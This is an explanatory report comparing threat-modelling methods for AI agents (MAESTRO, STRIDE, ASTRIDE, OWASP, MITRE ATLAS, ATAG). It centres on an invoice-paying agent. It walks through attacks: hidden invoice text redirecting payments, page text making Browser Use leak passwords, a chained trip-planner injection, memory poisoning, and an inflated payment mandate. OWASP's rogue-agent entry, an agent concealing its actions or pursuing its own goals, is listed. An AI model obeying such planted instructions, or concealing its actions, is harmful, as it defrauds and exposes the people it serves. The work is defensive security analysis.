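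A different scale can also change the order. MAESTRO's *Risk Scoring Methodology*, another page of the playbook, defines four levels of severity and four of likelihood in words, and the analyst looks up the combined rating in a grid. On this scale the hidden text would probably be critical, the false note and the stolen credential high, and the log medium. The credential would be high because its theft is "unlikely", which here means that several controls must fail at once. If a single failure could expose it, the likelihood would rise to "possible" and the rating to critical.

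### What the scores mean

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) explains that grades like these form an ordinal scale, which gives their order but not the distance between them. The numbers stand in for labels such as "high" and "moderate", so their product has no clear meaning, and a score of 20 does not mean twice the risk of a score of 10.

Multiplying the grades can even reverse the true order. Krisper gives the example of two fuel leaks. The first spills an ounce five times an hour (52.5 pounds a week), and the second spills 10 pounds once a week. A risk matrix from a US military standard grades each spill by its size, so it rates the first leak as medium and the second as high, even though the first loses more fuel.

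The invoice agent's scores may have the same fault. Suppose hidden text costs the company $9,000 twice a year, or $18,000 a year. Suppose also that a thief steals the bank credential once in twenty years but takes $2 million, since the agent's $10,000 limit doesn't apply to someone who deals with the bank directly. The theft averages $100,000 a year, over five times as much, yet it scores 10 and the hidden text scores 20. Both have an impact of 5 because that is the top of the scale.

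The playbook also has a formula for the risk that remains after mitigation. It numbers the risk levels from 1 (low) to 4 (critical) and multiplies by the share of the mitigation still missing, so a critical threat with a half-finished mitigation becomes a 2, or medium. A complete mitigation brings any threat to zero. MAESTRO's guide warns that the formula is only a starting point and tells analysts to count a mitigation as partial if it covers only part of the threat. The payment service without purchase-order matching would count as a partial mitigation, because an inflated amount would still get through.

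Krisper would replace risk matrices with estimated ranges of probability and loss, then simulate many possible outcomes. For a new kind of agent the ranges would be very wide, but a likelihood of "somewhere between 1% and 20% a year" at least shows how little the company knows, which a score of 2 would hide. Simple scores are still useful for a first sorting and for exposing disagreements. If one colleague scores the credential theft 2 and another scores it 4, they probably have different beliefs about the vendor's server, and they can check.

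### A network-monitoring agent

Zambare and colleagues also tested some of the threats in their MAESTRO analysis. Their prototype captures network traffic, interprets it with a language model and displays the results on a dashboard. They scored ten threats by multiplying likelihood, impact and exploitability, each graded from 1 to 3. Overloading the agent scored 27, the maximum, while poisoning its knowledge base scored 9, the joint lowest.

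They tested the overload by replaying a recorded denial-of-service attack at 10,000 packets a second. The dashboard normally updated every 7 to 8 seconds, but during the attack the interval grew to more than 13 seconds. One passage of the paper instead describes a roughly thirteenfold increase, which doesn't fit the other figures.

For the poisoning test, they added 20 false reports of severe attacks to the file where the agent keeps its history. The agent responded as if the network were under heavy attack and recorded traffic for much longer than usual. The large recordings slowed detection and strained the processor and memory. The false data in layer 2 had much the same effect as the overload attack.

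The paper concludes that this attack takes little effort and does a lot of harm, yet its risk table lists exploitability as low. A high rating would have raised the score from 9 to 27, equal to the overload's score. The low rating may be defensible, because the researchers edited the file by hand and a real attacker would first need access to it, but then the high likelihood rating is hard to explain. The two factors overlap, and Krisper warns that strongly correlated factors add little information.

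The layers caused problems here too, because four of the ten threats have one primary layer in the mapping table and a different one in the scoring table.

### A browsing agent

*The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* gives each threat a single severity label that combines likelihood and impact. It rates theft from the credential store as critical and poisoning of the agent's working memory as low, whereas in the invoice example the false note scores slightly higher than the stolen credential. Both analyses could be right, since they concern different agents. But the paper doesn't give likelihood and impact separately, so a reader can't tell whether memory poisoning got a low rating for being improbable or for being fairly harmless.

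The authors then read the code of Browser Use, a popular open-source browsing agent, and found two flaws. One was in the check that kept the agent to a list of permitted websites. A web address can contain a username before the real destination, and the check treated the username as the destination. An attacker could put the name of a permitted site there and send the agent to a site that wasn't on the list. The developers fixed this flaw in version 0.1.45.

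The other flaw let a web page steal passwords through prompt injection. Browser Use hid passwords from the model by giving it placeholders, which the software replaced with the real values when the agent acted. The researchers planted text on a page telling the agent to collect the placeholders and submit them to a site the researchers controlled. In MAESTRO's terms, page content in layer 2 misled the model in layer 1, which then used the agent's tools in layer 3 to leak secrets from layer 6. The invoice attack follows a similar path but results in a payment instead of stolen passwords.

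The researchers scored the web-address flaw at 9.3 out of 10 (critical). *CVE-2025-47241* (2025), the flaw's entry in the catalogue of INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives it 4.0 (medium). Much of the difference may arise because the researchers considered what an attacker could do by combining the flaw with prompt injection, while the catalogue entry describes only the mistake in reading addresses.

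## How does a layered framework compare with other security methods?

An analyst could have found most of the threats to the invoice agent without MAESTRO. Security teams have worried about stolen credentials and altered logs for decades, and they can find these threats easily with older methods. Hidden text in an invoice is a harder case, and much of the argument for layered frameworks is about whether an analyst using the older methods would have caught it.

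The alternatives do several different jobs, and a company can use all of them together. Like MAESTRO, general methods such as STRIDE are procedures for searching a system for threats. Threat catalogues list known attacks, attack graphs show how several weaknesses can combine into one attack, and principles such as zero trust limit what a compromised agent can reach.

### STRIDE

STRIDE is the most established of the general methods. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg invented it in 1999 and Microsoft adopted it in 2002, according to *Threat Modeling* (Shevchenko, Chick and colleagues, 2018), a survey of twelve methods by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The name comes from the initials of six categories of threat, each of which violates a property that a secure system should have.

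| Category | Property it violates | Example in the invoice system |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A criminal sends an invoice in a regular supplier's name |
| Tampering | Integrity | Somebody changes an account number in the supplier database |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | An employee denies approving a payment, and no record settles it |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | A trace exposes suppliers' bank details |
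| Denial of service | Availability | Thousands of junk invoices keep the agent from the real ones |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Somebody with no right to make payments gets the agent to make one |

The analyst draws a data-flow diagram, then considers which of the six STRIDE categories could apply to each element and data flow. Even the simplest diagram of the invoice agent has five elements (the suppliers, the bank, the agent, the ledger and the agent's memory) and four data flows between them, which makes 54 combinations. An analyst can dismiss many of these quickly, but Shevchenko and colleagues warn that the number of threats can grow rapidly as a system becomes more complex. They describe STRIDE as easy to adopt but time-consuming.

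Suppose the analyst reaches the arrow from the mailbox to the agent. A dishonest supplier could hide text in an invoice and send it from a genuine address, without tampering with an email in transit or spoofing an identity. The analyst might therefore mark both categories as covered. STRIDE's elevation of privilege category does fit, because the supplier gets the agent to send the company's money where the supplier has no right to direct it. But the analyst will think of this attack only if they already know that a language model may follow instructions in text it reads.

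The data-flow diagram is also a weakness because, as Shevchenko and colleagues note, it can't represent security decisions in a system's design. The invoice agent's diagram would look the same whether the $10,000 limit was a sentence in the prompt or a check in the payment software.

### Other general methods

The table compares STRIDE with five other general methods and with MAESTRO. The drawbacks listed for every method except MAESTRO come from Shevchenko and colleagues' 2018 survey, so some of the complaints about documentation may be out of date.

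| Method | What the analyst examines | What it produces | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Each element or interaction in a data-flow diagram | Threats in six categories, with mitigations | Easy to learn, slow to apply |
| PASTA | Business objectives, the application and its likely attackers | Scored threats, with their business impact and countermeasures | Laborious, but well documented |
| LINDDUN | Each element of a data-flow diagram, for privacy | Privacy threats and remedies | Labour-intensive |
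| OCTAVE | An organisation's critical assets | A security strategy and plans | A large time commitment; vague documentation |
| Trike | What each actor may do to each asset | Breaches of those permissions, with risk scores | Partly automated; vague documentation |
| VAST | Applications and the infrastructure that runs them | Separate threat models for each | Automated and suited to large organisations; little public documentation |
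| MAESTRO | Seven architectural layers and the links between them | Ranked threats and mitigations | Half an hour for the quick version, far more for a system of many agents |

PASTA (Process for Attack Simulation and Threat Analysis) has seven stages. The team first defines its business objectives. It then maps the software and its dependencies, looks for weaknesses, and builds attack trees, which are diagrams with the attacker's goal at the root and the ways of reaching it as branches. In the last stage, it estimates the business impact of attacks. A PASTA team working on the invoice agent would have to estimate what each attack could cost the company. That might have revealed that the five-point impact scale gave the same grade to a $9,000 loss and a $2 million one.

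LINDDUN covers privacy threats in seven categories: linkability, identifiability, non-repudiation, detectability, disclosure of information, unawareness and non-compliance. Non-repudiation directly opposes STRIDE's repudiation category. Under STRIDE, it is a threat if people can deny what they did, but under LINDDUN it can be a threat if they can't, because a permanent record of their actions may expose them. For agents, a detailed trace therefore addresses the first threat but worsens the second.

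OCTAVE (Operationally Critical Threat, Asset, and Vulnerability Evaluation) helps a whole organisation assess its risks. It would help a company decide whether paying invoices is a critical activity, but it wouldn't reveal much about the agent. VAST (Visual, Agile, and Simple Threat modelling) grew out of a commercial tool and suits companies that need to model many applications.

Trike is little known but relevant to agents, because using it would force a team to write down exactly what its agent is allowed to do. The analyst makes a grid of actors and assets, then records whether each actor may create, read, update or delete each asset, and under what rules. For example, the invoice agent could read the supplier database but not update it, and could create a payment only against a matching purchase order. Trike's threat categories are limited to elevation of privilege and denial of service.

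### The case that these methods miss agents

Huang assessed all six older methods when introducing MAESTRO and broadly concluded that each is useful but needs additions for AI. The alleged gaps fall mainly into three areas.

- Autonomy: analysts struggle to anticipate what an agent will decide to do, and its goals may drift from the intended ones. Huang's example is a corrupted trading agent that maximises losses instead of gains.
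- Attacks on machine learning: an attacker might poison a self-driving car's training data so that it misidentifies stop signs, put stickers on real signs to fool it, or copy a model by sending it queries.
- Interaction between agents: agents in a market might collude to manipulate prices, or compete for resources in a way that harms everyone.

Zambare and colleagues similarly complain that the older methods can't follow a threat through an agent's memory, planning and use of tools. In *Taking Maestro in Stride* (2026), the security firm Bishop Fox gives a more precise reason, which is that an agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at the same time. It can also be a trusted insider to one part of the system and a potentially hostile outsider to another. This is difficult for STRIDE because an analyst normally gives each element one role and asks questions suited to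 that role.

This makes the autonomy and interaction gaps fairly convincing. The machine-learning gap is less convincing, because STRIDE's categories are deliberately general. Poisoning training data is a form of tampering, and copying a model is information disclosure. STRIDE doesn't name the classic database attacks either, and analysts have always had to learn about those elsewhere. Huang also lists supply-chain security as a gap, although PASTA's second stage already has the team record its software dependencies.

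MAESTRO doesn't solve the autonomy problem either. An analyst who works through all seven layers still can't predict the order in which the agent will use its tools. The layer lists include entries such as goal manipulation, which help the analyst remember to consider an agent that pursues the wrong goal, but the analyst could add such entries to STRIDE just as easily.

### Extending STRIDE

Several attempts to classify agent threats suggest that older security categories cover most of them. *MCPThreatHive* (2026), a paper on gathering intelligence about threats to the Model Context Protocol, uses an earlier taxonomy that assigns all 38 of its threats to STRIDE categories. The MAESTRO playbook compares agent threats with CWE, a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. Twelve of OWASP's original fifteen agent threats have at least an approximate counterpart in CWE. The other three are cascading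 hallucinations, overwhelming the human reviewer and manipulating people's trust in the agent. The last two depend as much on human psychology as on AI.

Novack (2025), in *Agentic AI Security*, found more threats that didn't fit STRIDE. Novack added two categories, "lack of accountability" and "misunderstanding", and placed 7 of 25 OWASP threats in them. The results probably differ as much because of the categories available as because of the threats, since an analyst who has only STRIDE's six categories will fit every threat into them. Novack works for a company that sells explainability tools for AI, which are among the remedies the article recommends, and so has some commercial interest in finding threats that older controls don't address.

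None of these exercises shows that an analyst using STRIDE would have found the threats. Classifying prompt injection as elevation of privilege is easy once somebody has described the attack. *MCPThreatHive* itself draws this distinction, calling STRIDE's six categories a useful backbone for classification but saying that the framework doesn't naturally capture attacks on a model's reasoning.

The most direct remedy is to add the missing category. *ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) adds a category A, for "AI Agent-Specific Attacks", to STRIDE's six. It covers prompt injection, context poisoning (planting false information in the agent's memory or prompt), unsafe use of tools, and subversion of the agent's reasoning. An analyst who already knows STRIDE has only one more category to consider for each element. In the invoice system, an analyst who considered category A at the arrow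 from the mailbox would readily identify the hidden text as a threat.

Bandara and colleagues also automated the method. Three vision-language models, which can interpret images as well as text, each examine a diagram of the system and list the threats they find, the affected components and possible mitigations. A separate language model then reconciles the three lists into one threat model. Further training the vision-language models on two-thirds of a set of about 1,200 automatically generated examples took 27 minutes.

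The evidence that this works is thin. Before the extra training, one model found only prompt injection in a sample diagram, and afterwards it also found context poisoning and unsafe tool use. The evaluation consists mostly of such before-and-after examples and training curves. The curves show signs of overfitting, meaning that the model may have learned the peculiarities of its training examples. *Beyond the Mandate* considered testing ASTRIDE but found no public materials for reproducing the analysis. The extra category is useful even without the automation and takes almost no effort to adopt.

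### When STRIDE is enough

Bishop Fox worked through three versions of an agent that books corporate flights. The simplest version only looks up approved vendors and employees' travel profiles in an internal database. Bishop Fox concluded that replacing this agent with an ordinary program would not materially change the threats, so STRIDE was sufficient.

The second version buys tickets from outside vendors and has access to the company's approval process. A vendor could now send back data containing an instruction to skip the approval. It could also move part of the price into extra fees so that an expensive flight looks cheapest. The fee trick needs no injected instruction or tampering, so a STRIDE analyst could easily miss it, whereas Novack's "misunderstanding" category would fit it well. Bishop Fox applied the MAESTRO layers to this version and found threats from the model down to the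 server.

Bishop Fox combined the methods in the third version because the layers had left out actors and trust boundaries. The combined diagram included an employee who might make a mistake, an outside AI system trying to influence the agent, and a malicious person. It also showed that the agent could write to the approval database, so someone might get it to approve its own purchases. This threat is tampering in STRIDE. Bishop Fox put it in MAESTRO's layer 4 but had put nearly the same threat in layer 6 in the second version, which is another example of how hard it is to apply the layers consistently.

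The example has not been independently checked, and Bishop Fox sells threat-modelling services, but the example's practical lesson still seems sound. An analyst can rely less on STRIDE alone as an agent takes in more from outsiders and can do more without approval. The MAESTRO playbook also describes the methods as complementary and matches each STRIDE category to layers. Repudiation, for instance, belongs mainly to layer 5, where the logs are.

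### Threat catalogues

A catalogue lists possible threats, and a method helps the analyst work out where to look for them. OWASP's catalogue has an entry for memory poisoning, but the analyst still has to notice that the invoice agent's saved notes may contain text written by a stranger. Working through a diagram would lead the analyst to the notes but might not suggest what an attacker could do there. MAESTRO combines the two by listing threats for each of its layers.

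OWASP deliberately chose no method for its catalogue of agent threats, believing that methodologies can put off newcomers. It describes MAESTRO as a comprehensive extension of STRIDE and advises readers to pick whatever method suits their organisation. The catalogue also includes questions about the agent that lead readers to the relevant threats. There is one group of threats for agents that decide their own steps and another for agents that rely on stored memory. The invoice agent does both, so its analyst would reach goal manipulation and memory poisoning within the first two questions.

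Version 1.1, from December 2025, added two threats to the catalogue's original fifteen. T16 covers flaws in the protocols that agents use to communicate with tools and with each other, and T17 covers compromised supply chain components. The MAESTRO playbook had already given those numbers to other threats (its T16 is model inconsistency), so names are more reliable than numbers for comparing two threat models.

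On 9 December 2025 OWASP also released a shorter list for people who need priorities. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, introduced its ten entries:

- ASI01, agent goal hijack: hidden instructions redirect the agent.
- ASI02, tool misuse: the agent uses a legitimate tool destructively.
- ASI03, identity and privilege abuse: leaked credentials let an agent act beyond its intended scope.
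- ASI04, agentic supply chain vulnerabilities: somebody poisons a component that the agent picks up as it runs.
- ASI05, unexpected code execution: ordinary language leads the agent to run an attacker's code.
- ASI06, memory and context poisoning: false information changes the agent's behaviour long afterwards.
- ASI07, insecure inter-agent communication: forged messages misdirect other agents.
- ASI08, cascading failures: a false signal spreads through automated steps and does more harm at each one.
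- ASI09, human-agent trust exploitation: a confident explanation persuades a person to approve something harmful.
- ASI10, rogue agents: an agent conceals what it does or acts on goals of its own.

Sotiropoulos and colleagues say these risks are not theoretical and give an example for six of the ten. Insecure communication between agents and cascading failures are among the four without one, perhaps because few companies were running large groups of agents in 2025. The MAESTRO playbook lists ten different names under the same codes, so OWASP is the better source for the names.

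MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue organised around what attackers do. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, built it as a companion to ATT&CK, its widely used catalogue of conventional attacks. Each tactic in ATLAS is an attacker's goal at some stage of an attack, such as stealing data, and each technique is a way to achieve it. Thoughtworks (2026), a technology consultancy, recommends ATLAS as a shared vocabulary because it found that teams without one often overlook security risks or treat them as a box-ticking exercise.

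Some criticisms of ATLAS quickly became outdated. In 2025, researchers complained that it concentrated on traditional machine learning and neglected agents. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) records a September 2025 release that added techniques aimed at agents and brought the total to 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report more than 45 further additions from one project and a switch to monthly releases. The training company EC-Council now gives a total of 170, which probably includes sub-techniques.

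ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique. "Feasible", for example, means that somebody has shown it to work in a research or academic setting. A team with a long list and little time can use these grades to deal with the better-established attacks first. Analysts can also use ATLAS after an incident. When MITRE (2026) investigated OpenClaw, an open-source agent, it mapped the attacks to ATLAS and looked for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on, because blocking one may stop several attacks.

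A catalogue can also be used to check a layered design. *Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2025) proposes a layered set of security controls and matches each ATLAS tactic to the layers that should counter it. This shows that every tactic has a place in the design, but not that the controls would stop an attack. The paper takes the match as confirmation that its design deals with the tactics effectively, though it describes the exercise as preliminary.

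ATFAA (Advanced Threat Framework for Autonomous AI Agents) is a smaller catalogue, with nine threats in five domains. Narajala and Narayan (2025), two Amazon Web Services employees, published it together with SHIELD, a set of mitigation strategies. The domains follow the ways in which agents differ from ordinary software:

- flaws in the agent's reasoning
- harm that persists over time
- misuse of the agent's ability to act
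- violations of trust boundaries
- ways around governance

ATFAA's domain for persistence is a helpful addition to a layered analysis. MAESTRO locates the false note about a supplier in layer 2, while ATFAA's grouping draws attention to the delay between planting the note and the first bad payment. One of ATFAA's threats also involves a "belief loop", in which an agent retrieves a false memory, acts on it and so reinforces it.

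Narajala and Narayan drew the nine threats from published research, their own analysis and the comments of seven experts. They acknowledge that the framework is mainly theoretical and still needs testing against real agents. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) judges the framework's mitigations strongest for infrastructure and trust boundaries, and the framework weakest on behaviour inside the model and on systems that combine several agent frameworks. MAESTRO's lists show roughly the same pattern.

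### Attack graphs

Unlike a list of threats, an attack graph shows which threats an attacker could link together, by tracing routes from an entry point to a goal. *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) adapts MulVAL, a program that generates attack graphs for computer networks, to systems of AI agents.

The analyst gives the program two kinds of statement. Facts describe the system, such as which agents exist, which agents send output to which others, which model each one uses and what weaknesses that model has. Rules describe how attacks work. A rule has the form

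L₀ :- L₁, …, Lₙ

which means that L₀ is true if all of L₁ to Lₙ are true. The program applies the rules to the facts to derive new facts, then applies them again to those. If it eventually derives the attacker's goal, the chain of rules it used is an attack path.

Gandhi and colleagues tested this on a trip planner with three agents. The first picks out the destination from the user's request, the second researches it on the web, and the third writes the itinerary.

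1. The destination agent is vulnerable to prompt injection because it accepts user input, its model can be tricked with a malicious link, and nothing screens the input. In the researchers' attack, an instruction added to the request tells the agent to favour a particular travel blog.
2. The research agent is vulnerable to "excessive agency", meaning that it does more than it should, because it takes input from the compromised first agent, can reach the internet, and uses a model with a suitable weakness. It visits the blog, where invisible text praises a bar at a location the attacker has chosen.
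3. The itinerary agent is vulnerable to misinformation because it takes input from the compromised research agent and produces the final answer. It sends the traveller to the bar.

The graph improves on a list by giving explicit conditions for each step. If the developers screen the first agent's input, the first condition fails and the whole path disappears from the graph. A similar rule for the invoice agent could be that an attacker can redirect a payment if the agent reads strangers' text and the payment tool accepts an account number from the agent. The payment service proposed earlier makes the second condition false, so it would remove this route no matter how easily the model was fooled.

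However, the graph can mislead if its rules are incomplete. In the trip planner, the second rule requires the previous agent to be compromised already, but the research agent browses the web and might come across a malicious page on its own. Under these rules, screening the user's input would make the planner look safe from this attack when it was not. The first rule also does not specify how the attacker gets an instruction into somebody else's request.

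ATAG can rank paths by risk. For each weakness, it looks up how often published attacks on the model involved succeeded, then multiplies these values along the path. If each of the three steps worked half the time, the path would score 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, ignoring an additional weight that each rule can carry. This assumes that the steps are independent. All three agents in the planner use GPT-4o-mini, so a trick that fools one may well fool the others, and the true figure could be higher.

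The success rates come from a database that Gandhi and colleagues built because no standard one existed. It had 44 attack records covering 37 versions of language models, little more than one per version. Companies replace their models often, so a team would have to keep adding records to get meaningful scores.

The researchers also modelled an email assistant with several cooperating agents, and report that ATAG captured all the attacks they had demonstrated. However, they wrote the rules to represent those attacks, so the tests show that ATAG can describe known attack chains but not that it would discover new ones.

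### Zero trust and least privilege

Least privilege means giving a person or program only the permissions it needs for its job. Zero trust means that a system checks each request on its merits, even if it comes from inside the company's network. Both are rules about access rather than ways to list threats, and they can limit the damage from an attack that no analyst foresaw.

They suit agents because agents are prone to a weakness called the confused deputy. OWASP's catalogue describes it as a person tricking an agent (the deputy) into using privileges that the person lacks. For example, somebody without access to a sensitive database might get an agent to query it for them. The database receives a valid request from a program with permission and returns the data. The hidden text in the invoice works the same way, since the supplier can't instruct the bank but the agent can.

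OWASP recommends limiting the agent's permissions when it acts for a user and checking that the user has the right to make the request. This check is difficult for the invoice agent because suppliers are entitled to ask for payment, though not to change the payee's account without independent confirmation. A rule about who may change bank details would stop the attack, but a rule about who may contact the agent would not.

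Permissions that look harmless individually can also be dangerous in combination. An agent that can read a customer database and send email could leak customer data, even if both tools enforce their own limits correctly. A threat model shows which combinations are dangerous. Without one, a company trying to apply least privilege may not know which permission to remove.

OWASP's Top 10 also introduces "least agency", which the security company Aikido summarises as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. The invoice agent illustrates how this differs from least privilege. Taking away its power to name a bank account reduces its privileges, while requiring it always to look up the supplier, match the purchase order and only then request payment, in that order, reduces its agency. The agent would become less flexible, but it doesn't need much flexibility to pay invoices.

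According to Bishop Fox, some organisations apply zero trust to agents by assuming that any internal agent could be an insider threat. Even a well-behaved agent can do the same harm as a malicious one if it follows a malicious instruction. Novack thinks companies should expand their existing access controls for agents before looking for replacements. These controls already cover passwords and permissions, but they don't show whether the company wants a payment that the agent is allowed to make, so somebody still has to check the agent's actions.

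### Which combination to use

STRIDE is a sensible starting point for a single agent. Many security teams already know it, and its diagram includes the trust boundaries that MAESTRO's original six steps omit. The analyst should treat the agent as a possible attacker as well as a process, and either add ASTRIDE's extra category or go through OWASP's agent threats. This may be enough for an agent that only looks things up in an internal database. The invoice agent reads strangers' text, keeps a memory and spends money, so its analyst should also use the MAESTRO layers as a checklist and then remove any privileges the agent does not need.

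The MAESTRO playbook gives slightly different advice. For a first threat model, it recommends MAESTRO with OWASP's separate Top 10 for language-model applications. For a thorough assessment of a company's systems, it puts STRIDE first and MAESTRO second. All six combinations it lists for different purposes include MAESTRO.

A system of several agents justifies the full layered analysis, and most of the time should go into threats that cross layers or pass between agents. OWASP's catalogue supplements this analysis better than STRIDE alone because it has entries for forged messages, misplaced trust and rogue agents. Each agent should also verify who sent a message and whether the sender is authorised to make the request. An attack graph is worth building for the few outcomes that the company most wants to prevent, such as an unauthorised payment. Someone has to write the graph's rules, so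 graphing every possible threat would probably take more work than it is worth. ATLAS is useful for testing defences with realistic attacks.

If a system holds personal data, the analyst should add LINDDUN to whichever security method they use. Huang suggests extending LINDDUN to cover membership inference, which matters mainly if the company has trained a model on personal records. Even the invoice agent may need a privacy analysis, because some suppliers are individuals and its traces contain their names and bank details. The analyst will have security reasons to keep full traces, so that nobody can dispute what the agent did, and privacy reasons to record less and delete it sooner. The company could record the supplier's number instead of the bank details, restrict who can read the traces, and set a date for deleting them.

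## How well do these methods find real threats?

The case for using MAESTRO instead of STRIDE, or alongside it, rests mostly on reasoning about what an analyst would probably notice. There doesn't seem to be a published experiment that counts the real threats missed by analysts using MAESTRO and by others using an older method. Researchers have mostly measured how much of a list of threats each method covers, which is easier, and every method they tested missed a good deal of the list.

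### Sixteen frameworks and 193 threats

The broadest comparison is *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, which the organisation Crew Scaler wrote in response to a request for information from NIST, the US standards agency. Crew Scaler compiled an 86-chapter description of how multi-agent systems work and had a generative AI model look for threats in each part, which produced about 1,700 candidates. One certified professional did the first review, and the final taxonomy has 193 items in nine categories.

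Sixteen frameworks then received a score on every item. A 1 means minimal guidance, a 2 means moderate or indirect guidance, and a 3 means a direct and specific mitigation. A framework's coverage is the share of the 193 items on which it scored at least 2.

| Framework | Coverage (2 or 3) | Direct mitigation (3) |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Agentic Security Initiative | 65.3% | 14.5% |
| Generative AI toolkit from the US Defense Department's digital and AI office | 62.2% | 4.7% |
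| ATFAA with SHIELD | 62.2% | 3.1% |
| MITRE ATLAS | 52.8% | 9.8% |

OWASP's 65.3% amounts to 126 items, but it has a direct mitigation for only 28 of them. First and second place are six items apart. A second scorer could easily reverse their order, and the paper gives no measure of agreement between scorers.

The paper doesn't score MAESTRO separately. It treats MAESTRO as part of OWASP's initiative, a suite of five documents, and scores the suite as a whole. STRIDE isn't among the 16 frameworks, so the ranking doesn't show which of the two finds more threats. The list does include a Cisco scanner that grew out of a MAESTRO analysis of Google's protocol for communication between agents. The scanner ranked in the lower group, mainly because it covers only that protocol.

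The percentages also depend on how the authors divided the subject. Injection has 7 items and non-determinism has 34, so a framework that fully addressed every kind of injection would gain less than four percentage points. Nothing suggests that these proportions match how often the attacks occur. Every framework scored 1 on the same five items. Three of these concern specialised planning algorithms that an invoice agent would be unlikely to use, and another is a catch-all for "other" risks, which no framework could address specifically.

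One of the paper's headline findings is that no framework covers a majority of any category. This can't be right under the paper's own definition, because OWASP covers 65.3% of all the items and so must cover at least that share of some category. The intended finding may have been that no category's average score across the 16 frameworks reached 1.6.

### One payment protocol, two methods

*Beyond the Mandate* comes closer to comparing MAESTRO and STRIDE directly. It analyses Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of rules for letting AI agents buy things. A shopper gives approval through a digitally signed "mandate" that sets out what the agent may buy and how much it may pay. The signature protects the mandate from later changes, but it doesn't protect the product descriptions, messages and tool results that the agent reads before writing the mandate.

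In one of the paper's demonstrations, a shopper asks for a camera costing no more than $50. The merchant claims in its catalogue that the purchase may need authorisation for up to $80. A second agent is supposed to catch such discrepancies, but it raises no objection because a recent update loosened its instructions. The shopper approves the mandate, believing that the extra $30 is only headroom. The merchant then charges $80, and every signature is valid.

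The researchers used MAESTRO to identify 48 threats to AP2, in five families. To see how many of these another method would find, they described the protocol to STRIDE-GPT, a tool that uses a language model for STRIDE analysis. They left MAESTRO's terms and the names of the 48 threats out of the descriptions. They ran the tool with GPT-5.3, once for each of five ways of deploying AP2, and the runs produced 124 threat scenarios.

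A different model, GPT-5.5, compared each of the 48 threats with all the scenarios. A full match required the same component, failure, effect and conditions. A partial match had the core failure and its effect but lacked some detail specific to AP2. The researchers checked every match and changed only one, from full to partial.

| Family of threats | Full match | Partial match | Missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
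| Semantic manipulation: the mandate doesn't reflect what the shopper wanted | 4 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Authority spoofing: the wrong party seems to have approved something | 5 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Supply chain and trust roots: the system relies on illegitimate software or services | 5 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| State binding: an approval comes apart from its transaction | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Accountability: the records can't show who was responsible | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
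| All families | 19 | 13 | 16 | 48 |

STRIDE-GPT found 32 of the 48 threats (two thirds) at least partly, and 40% in full. It did best on authority spoofing, as one might expect, since STRIDE has a category for spoofing. It did worst on accountability, even though STRIDE also has a category for repudiation. Accountability threats include missing records of what each agent decided and marketplaces that hide which seller set the terms.

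Two outside annotators, each with five years' experience in cybersecurity, then examined the 16 missed threats. One judged all 16 valid and distinct from the threats STRIDE-GPT had found. The other agreed on 15 but thought the remaining one overlapped with a threat already found, and the two settled on calling it distinct. Neither thought any of the 16 was unsupported by the protocol's design.

So the missed threats were probably not padding, though there may have been slightly fewer than 16. GPT-5.5 may have overlooked some matches. The annotators couldn't have noticed these because they received the catalogue and the protocol documents but not the 124 scenarios, and the researchers reviewed only the matches that GPT-5.5 found.

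All 124 STRIDE-GPT scenarios matched entries in the MAESTRO catalogue. This is the strongest point in MAESTRO's favour, because any unmatched scenario would have exposed a gap in the catalogue.

### Why the catalogue favours MAESTRO

The test measured how much of a MAESTRO catalogue STRIDE could recover. MAESTRO therefore scores 100% by construction, and threats that both methods missed aren't counted. If AP2 has 80 threats in total, the catalogue contains 60% of them and STRIDE-GPT found 40%. If a team built its catalogue with STRIDE and tested a MAESTRO tool against it, the tool would probably miss some threats too.

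The comparison also involved unequal effort, since the catalogue was the finished work of four researchers and the STRIDE results came from five automated runs. The researchers left out the official MAESTRO Analyzer, an automated tool, because it uses the same framework as their catalogue and so wouldn't be an independent check. That was reasonable for their purpose, but running the Analyzer could have helped separate the effect of the framework from the effect of the researchers' effort. If it had also missed 16 threats, that would suggest the researchers' effort mattered more than the framework's layers.

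It is unclear whether STRIDE-GPT represents STRIDE fairly. Running it several times on each deployment might have found more threats. But GPT-5.3 presumably already knew about prompt injection, and a person working from STRIDE's six categories might not have. Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, found that eight fairly small models couldn't reliably sort six known threats to 5G phone networks into STRIDE's categories. This is only a mild reason for doubt, because sorting a known threat is a different task from finding one, and GPT-5.3 is a much larger model.

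The AP2 researchers also built a scanner to look for the catalogue's threats in a working deployment. They tested it by planting threats in their own test system, because no complete public version of AP2 existed. The scanner found 14 of the 18 planted threats, with each threat counted once for every deployment it was planted in. All four that it missed were in the semantic manipulation family. One used poisoned tool descriptions, and another involved several agents whose individually valid steps added up to something the shopper didn't want. A tool built from the catalogue can therefore miss threats that the catalogue lists.

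### Do experts agree on severity?

*Beyond the Mandate* scores its threats with AIVSS, the Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System. The score combines two numbers, each from 0 to 10. CVSS is the standard severity score for software flaws. AARS is the sum of ten factors that can make a threat worse in an agent, such as autonomy, tool use and memory, and each factor counts as 0, 0.5 or 1. With no mitigations in place, the formula is

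AIVSS = (CVSS + AARS) / 2 × 0.97

The researchers multiplied the scores by 0.97, a small discount, because they were assessing demonstrations rather than attacks seen in real use. The threat in which false catalogue text misleads the agent before signing has a CVSS score of 8.3 and an AARS score of 6.5, for a final score of 7.2 after the discount. This puts it in the "High" band, which starts at 7.0. Eight of the 48 threats reached that band in at least one deployment.

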